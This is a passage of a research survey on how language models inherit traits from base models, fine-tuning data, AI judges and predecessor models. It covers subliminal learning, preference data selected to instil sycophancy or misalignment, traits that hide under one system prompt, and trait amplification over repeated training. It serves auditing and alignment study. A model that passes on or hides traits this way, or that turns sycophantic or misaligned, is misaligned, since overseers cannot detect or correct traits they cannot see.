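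The raw log-ratio can be large even for answers that both models would almost never write. If Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.6 and Gemma with probability 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.8. A scrap of code with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a trillion under Gemma has a log-ratio of 13.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.63 and the scrap of code about 0.000007. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. Those ten words scored highest.

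In a comparison of the real Gemma and Llama chat models, "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The measure did not specifically target agency or communion, so this contrast may be one of the largest differences between the two models' answers to that question. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

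Those 21 pairings used chat versions, which Meta and Google had already tuned in ways that could have widened the gap. The evidence that the gap begins in pretraining comes from one pair of small models. The researchers also did not identify which texts or other pretraining choices produced it.

### Identical ratings, two base models

The ten public judges differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and training settings for both. They trained one pair of judges on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

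With Skywork, the gap between the two judges was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, as the Gemma-based judge raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based judge raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but the gap never closed. Across all the runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. HelpSteer2, the best-documented set of human ratings in the NVIDIA chain, has about a tenth of that.

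More training data did not always close the gap between judges built on different base models. In an exploratory test, a judge built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based judge did, and its gap with the Llama-based judge persisted at 106,000 comparisons. Two public judges by other researchers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

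These judges received identical ratings, but most of the Skywork ratings did not come directly from people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who labeled the 81,973 pairs in the first version:

| Labeler | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

The version that Christian and colleagues used has about 5,000 fewer pairs, all from the ArmoRM portion. Only 7,221 pairs, all from HelpSteer2, are based on people's ratings of answer quality. The dataset's developers derived the other human-labeled pairs from safety labels, by ranking refusal higher when the request is harmful and compliance higher when it is not. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so the Gemma-based judge learned mostly from a Llama-based one.

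The subject matter may also explain why the gap survived. Almost two-thirds of the ArmoRM-labeled pairs concern mathematics or coding, and comparing two proofs has little bearing on whether love ranks above freedom. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary preference data leaves a base model's values partly in place, but 77,000 human judgments about values might have a different effect. Standard tests are unlikely to reveal the gap because they mostly measure other things. Skywork's own Llama-based and Gemma-based judges scored similarly on RewardBench (92.5 and 93.8), although the Gemma-based one was over three times larger.

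A separate experiment on students supports the same conclusion without relying on single words. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen and Llama chat models on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using two training methods. The researchers then asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative and to being kind. UltraFeedback moved both models toward informativeness, but Qwen stayed more informative than Llama with either dataset. The models still chose among eight short phrases, so neither study covers long answers, though the 2025 token-search paper found similar patterns in longer answers using an approximate search.

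### When supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stance

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually apply SFT, using examples written by another group of authors. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage changes a model's stated positions. They started from four pretrained models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

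SFT changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political positions, but the shifts match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, which GPT-3.5 often gave.

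Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, SimPO and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method with a separate reward model). They concluded that this stage rarely changed a model's positions because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance. To test that explanation, they had a Qwen model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it.

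The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of a supportive answer for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The supportive answer was preferred in the contrasting pairs.

| Topic | UltraFeedback: PPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: SimPO | Contrasting pairs: PPO | Contrasting pairs: DPO | Contrasting pairs: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 | −1 | +84 | +43 |
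| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 | +5 | +44 | +24 |

The explanation fits DPO well, since UltraFeedback barely moved the model and the contrasting pairs moved it a great deal. It fits PPO and SimPO less well, because UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, more than the contrasting pairs did. "Seldom" is therefore a fair summary for only some topics and methods. PPO's small effect with contrasting pairs also depended on the starting point. In models that began from Alpaca, PPO training on pairs that favored opposition cut support for immigration by 35 points.

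In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can undo what SFT has set. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give survey answers typical of Democrats, of Republicans, or of a mixture. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to balance. DPO on an even mixture changed each copy only slightly, and correcting an extreme copy with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers.

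Even the balanced copies behaved differently depending on their history. When told to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, models that had been neutral throughout switched 58% of the time. Models that had started out partisan and later become neutral switched only 5% to 7% of the time. An auditor who measured only their survey answers would have missed this difference.

These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, but a 2026 post from Google DeepMind reports a similar result for much larger ones. Researchers there applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the resulting models closely resembled the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers cautioned that this might not hold for other model families. The comparison also cannot separate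 the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

Pretraining does not determine every trait. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from pretraining to release and recorded the questions on which each model gave in when a user disagreed. The pattern in the released models was almost unrelated to the pattern in the pretrained ones, so it must have formed in later training. An auditor therefore has to investigate the origin of each trait separately.

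### Who a list of raters leaves out

A published list of everyone who rated answers for a judge, with all their votes, would omit the people who wrote the pretraining text, and nobody could name them all. A provenance record can at least give the exact base model and version, so that others can test what that model contributed. The list of raters would also omit whoever wrote the SFT examples. These writers are easier to trace but are often models themselves. Alpaca began with 175 human-written examples, and an OpenAI model generated the rest. WildChat's answers trace back to GPT-3.5 and the people whose judgments shaped it.

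Auditors can estimate the base model's share by retraining the judge on the same ratings with a different base model and seeing which verdicts change. The ratings alone can't explain the verdicts that change. Verdicts that stay the same could come from the ratings or from similar pretraining text. For example, both families of judges put several communion words in their top ten, which they could have learned from either source. To tell the two sources apart, auditors would also have to retrain the judge on different ratings with the same base model.

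The original human ratings enter the chain only once, and some of their information is lost at each step. But if a developer starts every generation from the same base model, each one gets that model's leanings in full, plus any that the previous judge passes on through its labels. After several rounds, the base model could influence a judge more than it influenced the first one, even if nobody had changed the base model or the ratings.

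## Traits passed from a judge to a student through labels and scores

A judge can also pass on traits unrelated to the answers it compares. The first evidence came from teacher models that write text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, the researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the original model to imitate the rest. The copy developed a preference for owls. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

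### Why teacher and student usually need the same base model

The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Nature Asia's summary of the paper gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two open models and proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

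A language model turns text into long lists of internal numbers called activations. Instructions such as "You love cats" shift the activations in a fairly constant direction, and researchers can add the same shift, known as a steering vector, to a model without those instructions. The shift makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which number sequences it writes. A student that starts as the same model learns to match those sequences by acquiring a similar shift, so it also comes to favor cats. Matching the sequences does not produce the same preference in a student built from a different model, because that model represents concepts differently.

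When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The explanation also helps predict which traits transfer. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favorite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The teacher and student may not need to match exactly, because steering vectors from two sibling models in the OLMo 3 family each helped predict the other's output, but vectors from OLMo worsened predictions of Qwen's number sequences.

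### A judge that chooses between lists of numbers

A student trained on labels normally sees nothing that the judge wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge's choices alone can carry a trait. They used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had neutral instructions and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers it was given. The judge was told that it loved a particular animal and thought about that animal all the time.

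The researchers did not ask the judge for its opinion. They calculated how probable each list was under the judge's instructions and subtracted the same figure for a neutral judge:

Δs = log p(list | judge loves cats) − log p(list | neutral judge)

The list with the highest Δs became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Suppose list A has a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat instructions and −40.3 without them, and list B has −35.0 and −34.9. The cat-loving judge assigns B a much higher probability, so its full score would favor B. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so A becomes the preferred answer. The subtraction removes almost everything except the effect of the cat instructions, so the trait is much easier to pass on than in ordinary training.

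Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these choices, another on the same choices with the labels swapped, and a control student on a neutral judge's choices. They then asked each student, in many wordings, to pick its favorite from five animals, and measured the probability it gave to the judge's animal. The table shows the shift relative to the control, on the researchers' scale, and the gap between the normal and swapped students after one and two rounds of training.

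| Animal and method | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, SFT | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Lion, SFT | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Panda, SFT | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Cat, DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion, DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda, DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

In the first round, every normal student moved toward the judge's animal and every swapped student moved away from it. The DPO results are the most informative because the normal and swapped students trained on identical pairs of lists and differed only in which list in each pair was labeled "preferred". This produced a large gap between them for cats and lions, but not for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker.

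For comparison, they also used Cloud and colleagues' method, training students on lists that the animal-loving model had written itself. Those students shifted by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. Choosing between a neutral student's lists had a similar effect for cats, a larger effect for lions and almost no effect for pandas.

In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists, the judge scored them, and training continued. The gap grew for all three animals with SFT and shrank for all three with DPO. Even with SFT, the growth for cats came entirely from the swapped student, while the normal student stayed at about +0.9. The abstract's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for SFT. No student became the next judge, so the experiment measures the effect of a second round with the same judge, not inheritance over two generations.

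In another test, closer to how developers use judges, the researchers showed the judge two lists and asked which better reflected its inner preferences. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the normal student favored the judge's animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. No effect would give about 50%, so if the labels had any effect, they pushed the students away from the judge's animal. When the judge had also been trained to prefer the animal, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. The questions were all versions of one question, so a chance difference between two training runs could produce figures this extreme. The evidence that a trait passes through a judge's stated verdicts is therefore weak.

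### A judge that gives only scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a trait still passes to the student when nobody subtracts a neutral judge's scores. In their experiments, the part of the score that judges with different animals share accounts for 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect on training, and Kim and Choi left all of it in.

The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers and the judge scores them. Training then measures how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more probable. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each judge was another copy of the student's own model, given a preference for one animal through either instructions or extra training. The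 students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the rules blocked the animals' names.

The score was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. The training method is standard, but AI judges more often rate quality or pick a winner than score by log-probability.

A student's preferences also drift during training for reasons unrelated to the animal, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one had, for example, a sloth-loving judge and the other a lemur-loving judge. The researchers measured each student's preference B, the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" over 40 test items. Transfer is half the difference between the two changes:

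S = ½ [(change in B with the sloth judge) − (change in B with the lemur judge)]

In one group of eight Llama pairs, B fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth-loving judge, so the students moved away from sloths. It fell by 0.77 with the lemur-loving judge, so S is about +0.09, in the judge's direction. An auditor who saw only the sloth-loving judge's students would have concluded that the judge had made them like sloths less.

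Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings, and excluded two because the untrained student broke the format rules too often. They found transfer in 17 of the 48 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning they expect no more than about 5% of those findings to be false. An eighteenth setting narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 favored the judge's animal, and six of them used number lists, which cannot contain letters. Before correction for multiple tests, 22 settings showed a significant effect toward the judge's animal and two showed the opposite. Chance alone would produce about 2.3 in each direction. Ten findings remain under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between settings.

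The shifts are small. S averaged 0.035 across the 18 settings, so the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gave each name a 50% chance, the other would give them about 52% and 48%.

In two settings, Kim and Choi also removed only the difference between the judges, by scoring every list with both judges and training both students on the average. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the students changed about as much overall as before. This confirms that the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, but the test is limited because two students with identical rewards can differ only by chance. They also doubled the disagreement, which would have given stronger evidence if the effect had reliably doubled. Instead, S rose in one setting and fell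 in the other, and neither change was clearly distinguishable from noise.

Replacing the eight scores with their ranks did not detectably change transfer in the same two settings. Keeping only the order of the answers, as preference labels do, therefore may not block the trait.

### How the preference reaches the student

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a trait can fail to pass at any of them.

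The first is emission, which means the judge's preference must affect its scores. In 45 of the 46 usable settings, judges that preferred different animals disagreed more about the same lists than judges that preferred the same animal. With invented words, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal's name made the judge favor larger or smaller values, regardless of the real animal's size.

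These scoring habits come mostly from the animal's name rather than the judge's attitude to the animal. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's instructions, the preferences for larger or smaller numbers largely stayed the same. When they trained students in six settings, transfer toward the named animal appeared in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. In one setting, "hate" moved the Qwen students toward the judge's animal slightly more than "love" did (0.053 against 0.038). A student can therefore come to favor something because its judge was told to hate it, so the student's preference is a poor guide to what the judge's developer intended.

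Absorption, the second stage, depends on the student. The lists that the judge favors must be ones that become more probable when the student's preference moves toward the animal. For the first training step, the size of the shift is approximately proportional to

corr(d, k) × σ_d × σ_k

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for a list, k is how much the list's log-probability rises when the student moves toward the judge's animal, and each σ is a standard deviation. If d and k are uncorrelated, the judges can disagree strongly without moving the student's preference.

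In the third stage, transfer, these shifts accumulate over 80 training steps. The student's lists change as it learns, so a judge that initially pushes it toward an animal can later push it away. More training does not always increase transfer. When the researchers extended one setting to 160 steps, S peaked at about 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

At the last stage, the shift has to change what the student says. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve settings. In two of them, the paired students differed in how often they chose the judge's animal, by 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points in the direction of the judge's preference, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests. The experiment therefore establishes a change in the student's probabilities, but not in the favorite animal it names.

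### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi next swapped the judges, so that Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings. The average S was 0.002, compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model. The judges' scores still reflected their preferences, but these favored different lists, and the student did not acquire them.

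Belonging to the same model family was not enough for transfer either. The researchers took eight settings where transfer had worked and substituted larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, from both the Llama and Qwen families. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer, including those where a larger Llama judged a smaller Llama or a larger Qwen judged a smaller Qwen.

These results suggest that such transfer was unlikely from GPT-4 to Zephyr, which was built on Mistral 7B. It is more plausible when a model judges answers from a close copy of itself. It could happen when Anthropic uses Claude to rank responses for future Claude models, but that depends on how similar successive models are, and a new base model might prevent it.

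*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an exception to the shared-base condition, using real preference data from the public dataset Tulu 2.5. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B to score 740,000 pairs of answers by how much a chosen instruction, such as one describing a sycophantic model, increased OLMo's preference for the answer already marked as better. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 3%, and trained several different models on them with DPO. The targeted trait, either sycophancy or misalignment, increased in every student compared with training on randomly chosen pairs.

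The trait in that experiment entered through the choice of which pairs to keep, not through changed labels. It probably crossed between models because ordinary answers, unlike lists of numbers, have meanings that all the models have learned. Developers often use a model to filter training data, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4, so the shared-base condition offers little protection against a biased filter.

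### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges whose instructions expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. The instructions for the paired judges expressed a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The researchers then tested how the students described their own manner.

Six of twelve settings showed established transfer at the end of training, four in the judge's direction and two against it. In one of those two, the student with the rude judge described itself as more polite than its partner did. The clearest positive result was for harshness in Qwen with invented words. In that setting, the answers implied by the student's probabilities when it had to choose between two descriptions of itself also shifted, but by less than one percentage point. The largest such shift in the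 judge's direction in any setting was one percentage point.

Kim and Choi call this a safety risk. The experiment shows that an undesirable disposition can pass through scores on meaningless text. But a model that describes itself as harsh may not treat users harshly, and the experiment did not measure how the model treats users.

### How far the animal experiments reach

The experiments with judges used students of 1 to 7 billion parameters, judges of at most 8 billion, and text with almost no meaning. Cloud and colleagues cautioned that the traits they tested, such as favorite animals and trees, were simplistic. Results also vary a good deal between settings. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of transfer depended on the animal, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank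 training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained all of a model's weights.

Variation between training runs is another reason for caution. Kim and Choi found that one pair of students gave almost no information about a setting, and that at least eight pairs were needed. Magistrali and colleagues describe training only one pair, a normal and a swapped student, per preference dataset. Their method produces a much purer signal, so it may need fewer runs, but the differences between animals in their results could be partly due to chance.

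Together, the experiments are good evidence that a judge can influence a student through choices that look meaningless, but they don't show how much this matters in a large pipeline. Real answers differ in accuracy, length and tone, and a judge's preferences about those probably have far more influence than its hidden associations. The evidence that judges keep values from their base models is stronger, since Christian and colleagues found such values in leading public reward models. An auditor with limited time should look for these inherited values first.

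### Auditing labels by reading them

Reading the training data would not have revealed the trait in most of these experiments. None of the 2.6 million number lists that Kim and Choi recorded contained an animal's name. A reader might have noticed something in only one established setting, where early lists of invented words included "squishy" and "gooey" and the judge that favored slugs scored such lists higher. The other 17 results held up without that setting. Comparing the labels with human ratings would not have helped either, because people have no reason to prefer one list of random numbers to another.

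With ordinary text, a reader can judge whether each label is reasonable, but the selected Tulu pairs show that individually reasonable labels can together teach a student a trait. Auditors therefore need to test the dataset or the judge as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt describing a dataset's hidden effect. SALVE detected the traits in the selected pairs and almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen pairs.

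Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge before training. The auditor would give the judge a list of named dispositions, each with its opposite, and check whether its scores change and whether the student is likely to absorb the change. In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, these checks helped predict the initial direction of transfer but were less useful for predicting whether transfer would happen. In the animal experiments, a prediction based on absorption was right 57% of the time, while always predicting "not established" would have been right 61%.

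Such tests also require the auditor to guess which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. An auditor who tested only for emerald would underestimate the effect.

The most direct check is to change the judge and see what happens to the student, as both experiments with judges did. Besides the finished labels, the developer would have to keep the judge's weights and instructions, the student's starting weights, and all the answers that the judge scored, including those that never became training examples.

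## One trait followed through ten generations of models

In the experiments with AI judges, no student went on to teach or judge a successor, so those experiments don't show how long an inherited trait lasts. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) followed seven traits through repeated rounds of three kinds of training. In both studies, each model passed on text it had written, not verdicts on other models' answers. Verdicts may carry a trait more weakly or more strongly than text, so the rates of decay in these studies may not apply to chains of judges.

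### How the owl preference passed from model to model

Vo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on 90 pairs of questions and answers. Some questions asked about animals and others were as open as "What's on your mind?", but every answer praised owls. This teacher model, generation zero, then wrote 30,000 continuations of random number lists, and a filter kept only those made up entirely of digits, spaces and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered lists. That copy, generation one, wrote the lists for generation two, and so on to generation ten. Only generation zero was trained on text about owls. Each later model started from the original Qwen, so a preference for owls could reach it only through its predecessor's numbers.

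Vo and colleagues ran this chain three times, each time with a new teacher. Teachers differed greatly in how reliably they produced only numbers. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose one of their three teachers in advance and the other two because much of their output passed.

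They also ran a chain from the teacher with the lowest share, which left only 444 lists for its student, and the preference did not pass to that student. The shortage of data could explain this. Students trained on 444 lists from a successful teacher mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, close to the untouched model's 2.5% on the same questions, while a student trained on all of that teacher's lists reached 36.7%. The three main chains therefore show how the preference declines after it has passed to a first student, but not how often it passes.

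### Owl mentions and internal activations

The simpler of the two measures counts the answers that contain the word "owl". The researchers asked each model 20 new questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each. To check that a mention meant a preference, they had a person who had not seen the counts judge 340 answers, and the person's judgments matched the count every time. The original Qwen model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

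The other measure uses the models' activations. Vo and colleagues gave the same question to a teacher and to the original model, recorded the activations at the last token of the question, and averaged the difference over a set of questions:

d = average of [h(teacher, q) − h(original, q)]

Here h(M, q) is the list of activations in model M for question q, and d is the direction in which owl training moved the model. For a student, the researchers measured how far it had moved from the original model along that direction:

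π = v · [h(student, q) − h(original, q)]

Here, v is the direction rescaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With only two activations and v = (1, 0), a student that moved by (3, 4) would get a π of 3, because the movement of 4 is perpendicular to v. For each chain, Vo and colleagues built v from the teachers of the other two chains, so a student could not score highly by copying quirks unique to its own teacher. They then divided each student's π by its teacher's, so a value of 1 means the student moved as far along v as its teacher did.

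### Ten generations of decline

The teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers. The rate fell to 55.6% at generation one and 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) at generation ten, when the three chains ranged from 18% to 25%. The internal measure, taken at layer 24 of the model's 28 layers, fell much less, to about 0.75 at generation one and 0.575 at generation ten. In an early layer, the value at generation ten was 0.472.

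Both measures fell more at the first step than at any later one. That was also the only step that changed the kind of training data, from text about owls to numbers, so the size of the drop may be a poor guide to how much is lost at an ordinary step.

After the first step, the decline slowed. Unlike the margin in the earlier calculation for judges, which shrank by a fifth at every link, the owl measure shrank by less and less. On average, each student kept 95.5% of its predecessor's reading between generations one and five, and 98.5% between generations five and ten. A power law fits this pattern closely:

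π at generation k = (π at generation 1) × k^(−0.11)

Under this formula, generation two keeps 92.7% of the previous generation's reading and generation ten keeps 98.8%. The reading falls by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Vo and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first seven generations and predicting the next three. The predictions were 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the same curve continued, the reading would be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100.

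A power law of this kind approaches zero very slowly. The reading would not fall to half its generation-ten value until about generation 5,450. Over the first ten generations, the curve could look almost the same as one that levels off at, say, 0.4.

It is also unclear whether the owl mentions would fall to zero or level off. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to them, one that falls 9% per generation toward zero and one that levels off at 23%. The second fits slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But the curves differ by only about 3 percentage points at generation ten, which is roughly the random error in a count of 180 answers. By generation 30, the first would be below 4% and the second still at 23%.

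Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, proved that when a student model is trained to imitate a teacher that started from the same weights, a small enough training step cannot move the student away from the teacher. This helps explain why the preference did not reverse, but it puts no lower limit on how weak the preference can become.

The result is also limited to one harmless preference in one model, with low-rank training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Vo and colleagues note that transfer depended on low-rank training, as it did for Blank and colleagues. If a developer trained all of a student's weights, the owl preference might disappear in the first transfer.

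### The same models without their system prompt

Vo and colleagues trained every student with Qwen's default system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then repeated the test with an empty system prompt and with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. The last column of the table compares each internal reading with the same students' reading under the default prompt.

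| System prompt | Owl mentions, teachers | Owl mentions, generation ten | Internal measure, generation ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT identity | 97.2% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Empty | 80.0% | 0% | 30% |

With the empty prompt, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls, but their internal reading stayed positive on all 20 questions in all three chains. Twenty questions are too few to rule out rare mentions, and the students might still mention owls on up to 16% of such questions. Generation one already mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers with the empty prompt, compared with 100 of 180 with the default prompt, so the length of the chain did not cause the lack of mentions. The students most likely learned to express the preference only in the setting they were trained in.

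A positive reading does not prove that a student prefers owls. The researchers built a decoy direction from two sets of questions about dolphins, and the students' readings on it were about as high as on a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins. Students in the failed chain also had positive readings under the default prompt, at 15% to 18% of their teacher's.

Vo and colleagues therefore ran a stronger test, in which they took the difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model and added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. At the strongest setting reported in the main results, the original model mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% with the empty one. Differences from the failed chain, or from a chain whose first model had no owl training, produced no mentions of owls. So training had left something in the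 student that could produce owl answers with the empty prompt, even though the student itself gave none with that prompt. But the added difference was almost as large as the activations it changed, so the test does not show that the student would ever mention owls with the empty prompt on its own.

An auditor who finds no sign of a trait under one system prompt therefore has only weak evidence that the trait is gone. The provenance record should include the system prompts the developer used in training, so that others can repeat their tests under the same conditions.

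### Seven traits passed on in ordinary text

Roe and colleagues used ordinary, unfiltered writing rather than number lists to pass traits from one model to the next. They studied seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment in the form of reckless advice. They gave a model one of these traits with a small set of examples, had it answer open-ended requests for advice, and trained the next model on its answers.

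GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if

s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15 for some round j ≥ 4

where s is the trait score, M_seed is the first model with the trait and M_j is the model after j further rounds. If the first model scored 40, a score of 55 in the fifth round would count and a score of 54 would not.

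With SFT, each round restarted from the initial model, as in the owl experiment. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. "Idempotent" in the paper's title means that repeating the training changes nothing further. Growth was rare and depended on small details. The luck trait grew when the researchers used 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

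Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to repeat runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they retrained the first model too, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs. That figure exaggerates how fragile growth is, because some of the retrained models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

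Another experiment used document training, in which a model continues an opening line into a free-form document and the next model trains on those documents. This imitates, on a very small scale, what happens when AI-written web pages end up in pretraining data. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%).

These results suggest that imitation alone rarely strengthens a trait. However, most of the runs used tens or hundreds of examples per round, far fewer than commercial pipelines use.

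### Why restarting from the initial model matters

Preference training gave a different result. In each round of DPO, Roe and colleagues marked the previous model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, without a judge comparing them. This setup represents users who always prefer the newer model. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, luck and bliss grew reliably over a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and growth stopped after the second round.

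The difference is that an SFT student copies its predecessor, so once it matches the predecessor's level of a trait, training doesn't push it further. A DPO pair trains the student to be more like the newer model and less like the initial one, so every round pushes the trait in the same direction as long as those two models differ in it.

Those pushes add up only if each round starts from the model the last round produced. Suppose the initial model gives a superstitious answer 10% of the time, and one round of DPO multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.65. The rate then reaches 45% after four rounds and 86% after eight, whereas if every round restarts from the initial model, it ends at about 15% each time.

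Restarting also keeps the student near the initial model, because DPO discourages large moves away from each round's starting point. In the continued runs, that starting point changed every round, so nothing held the student close to the initial model.

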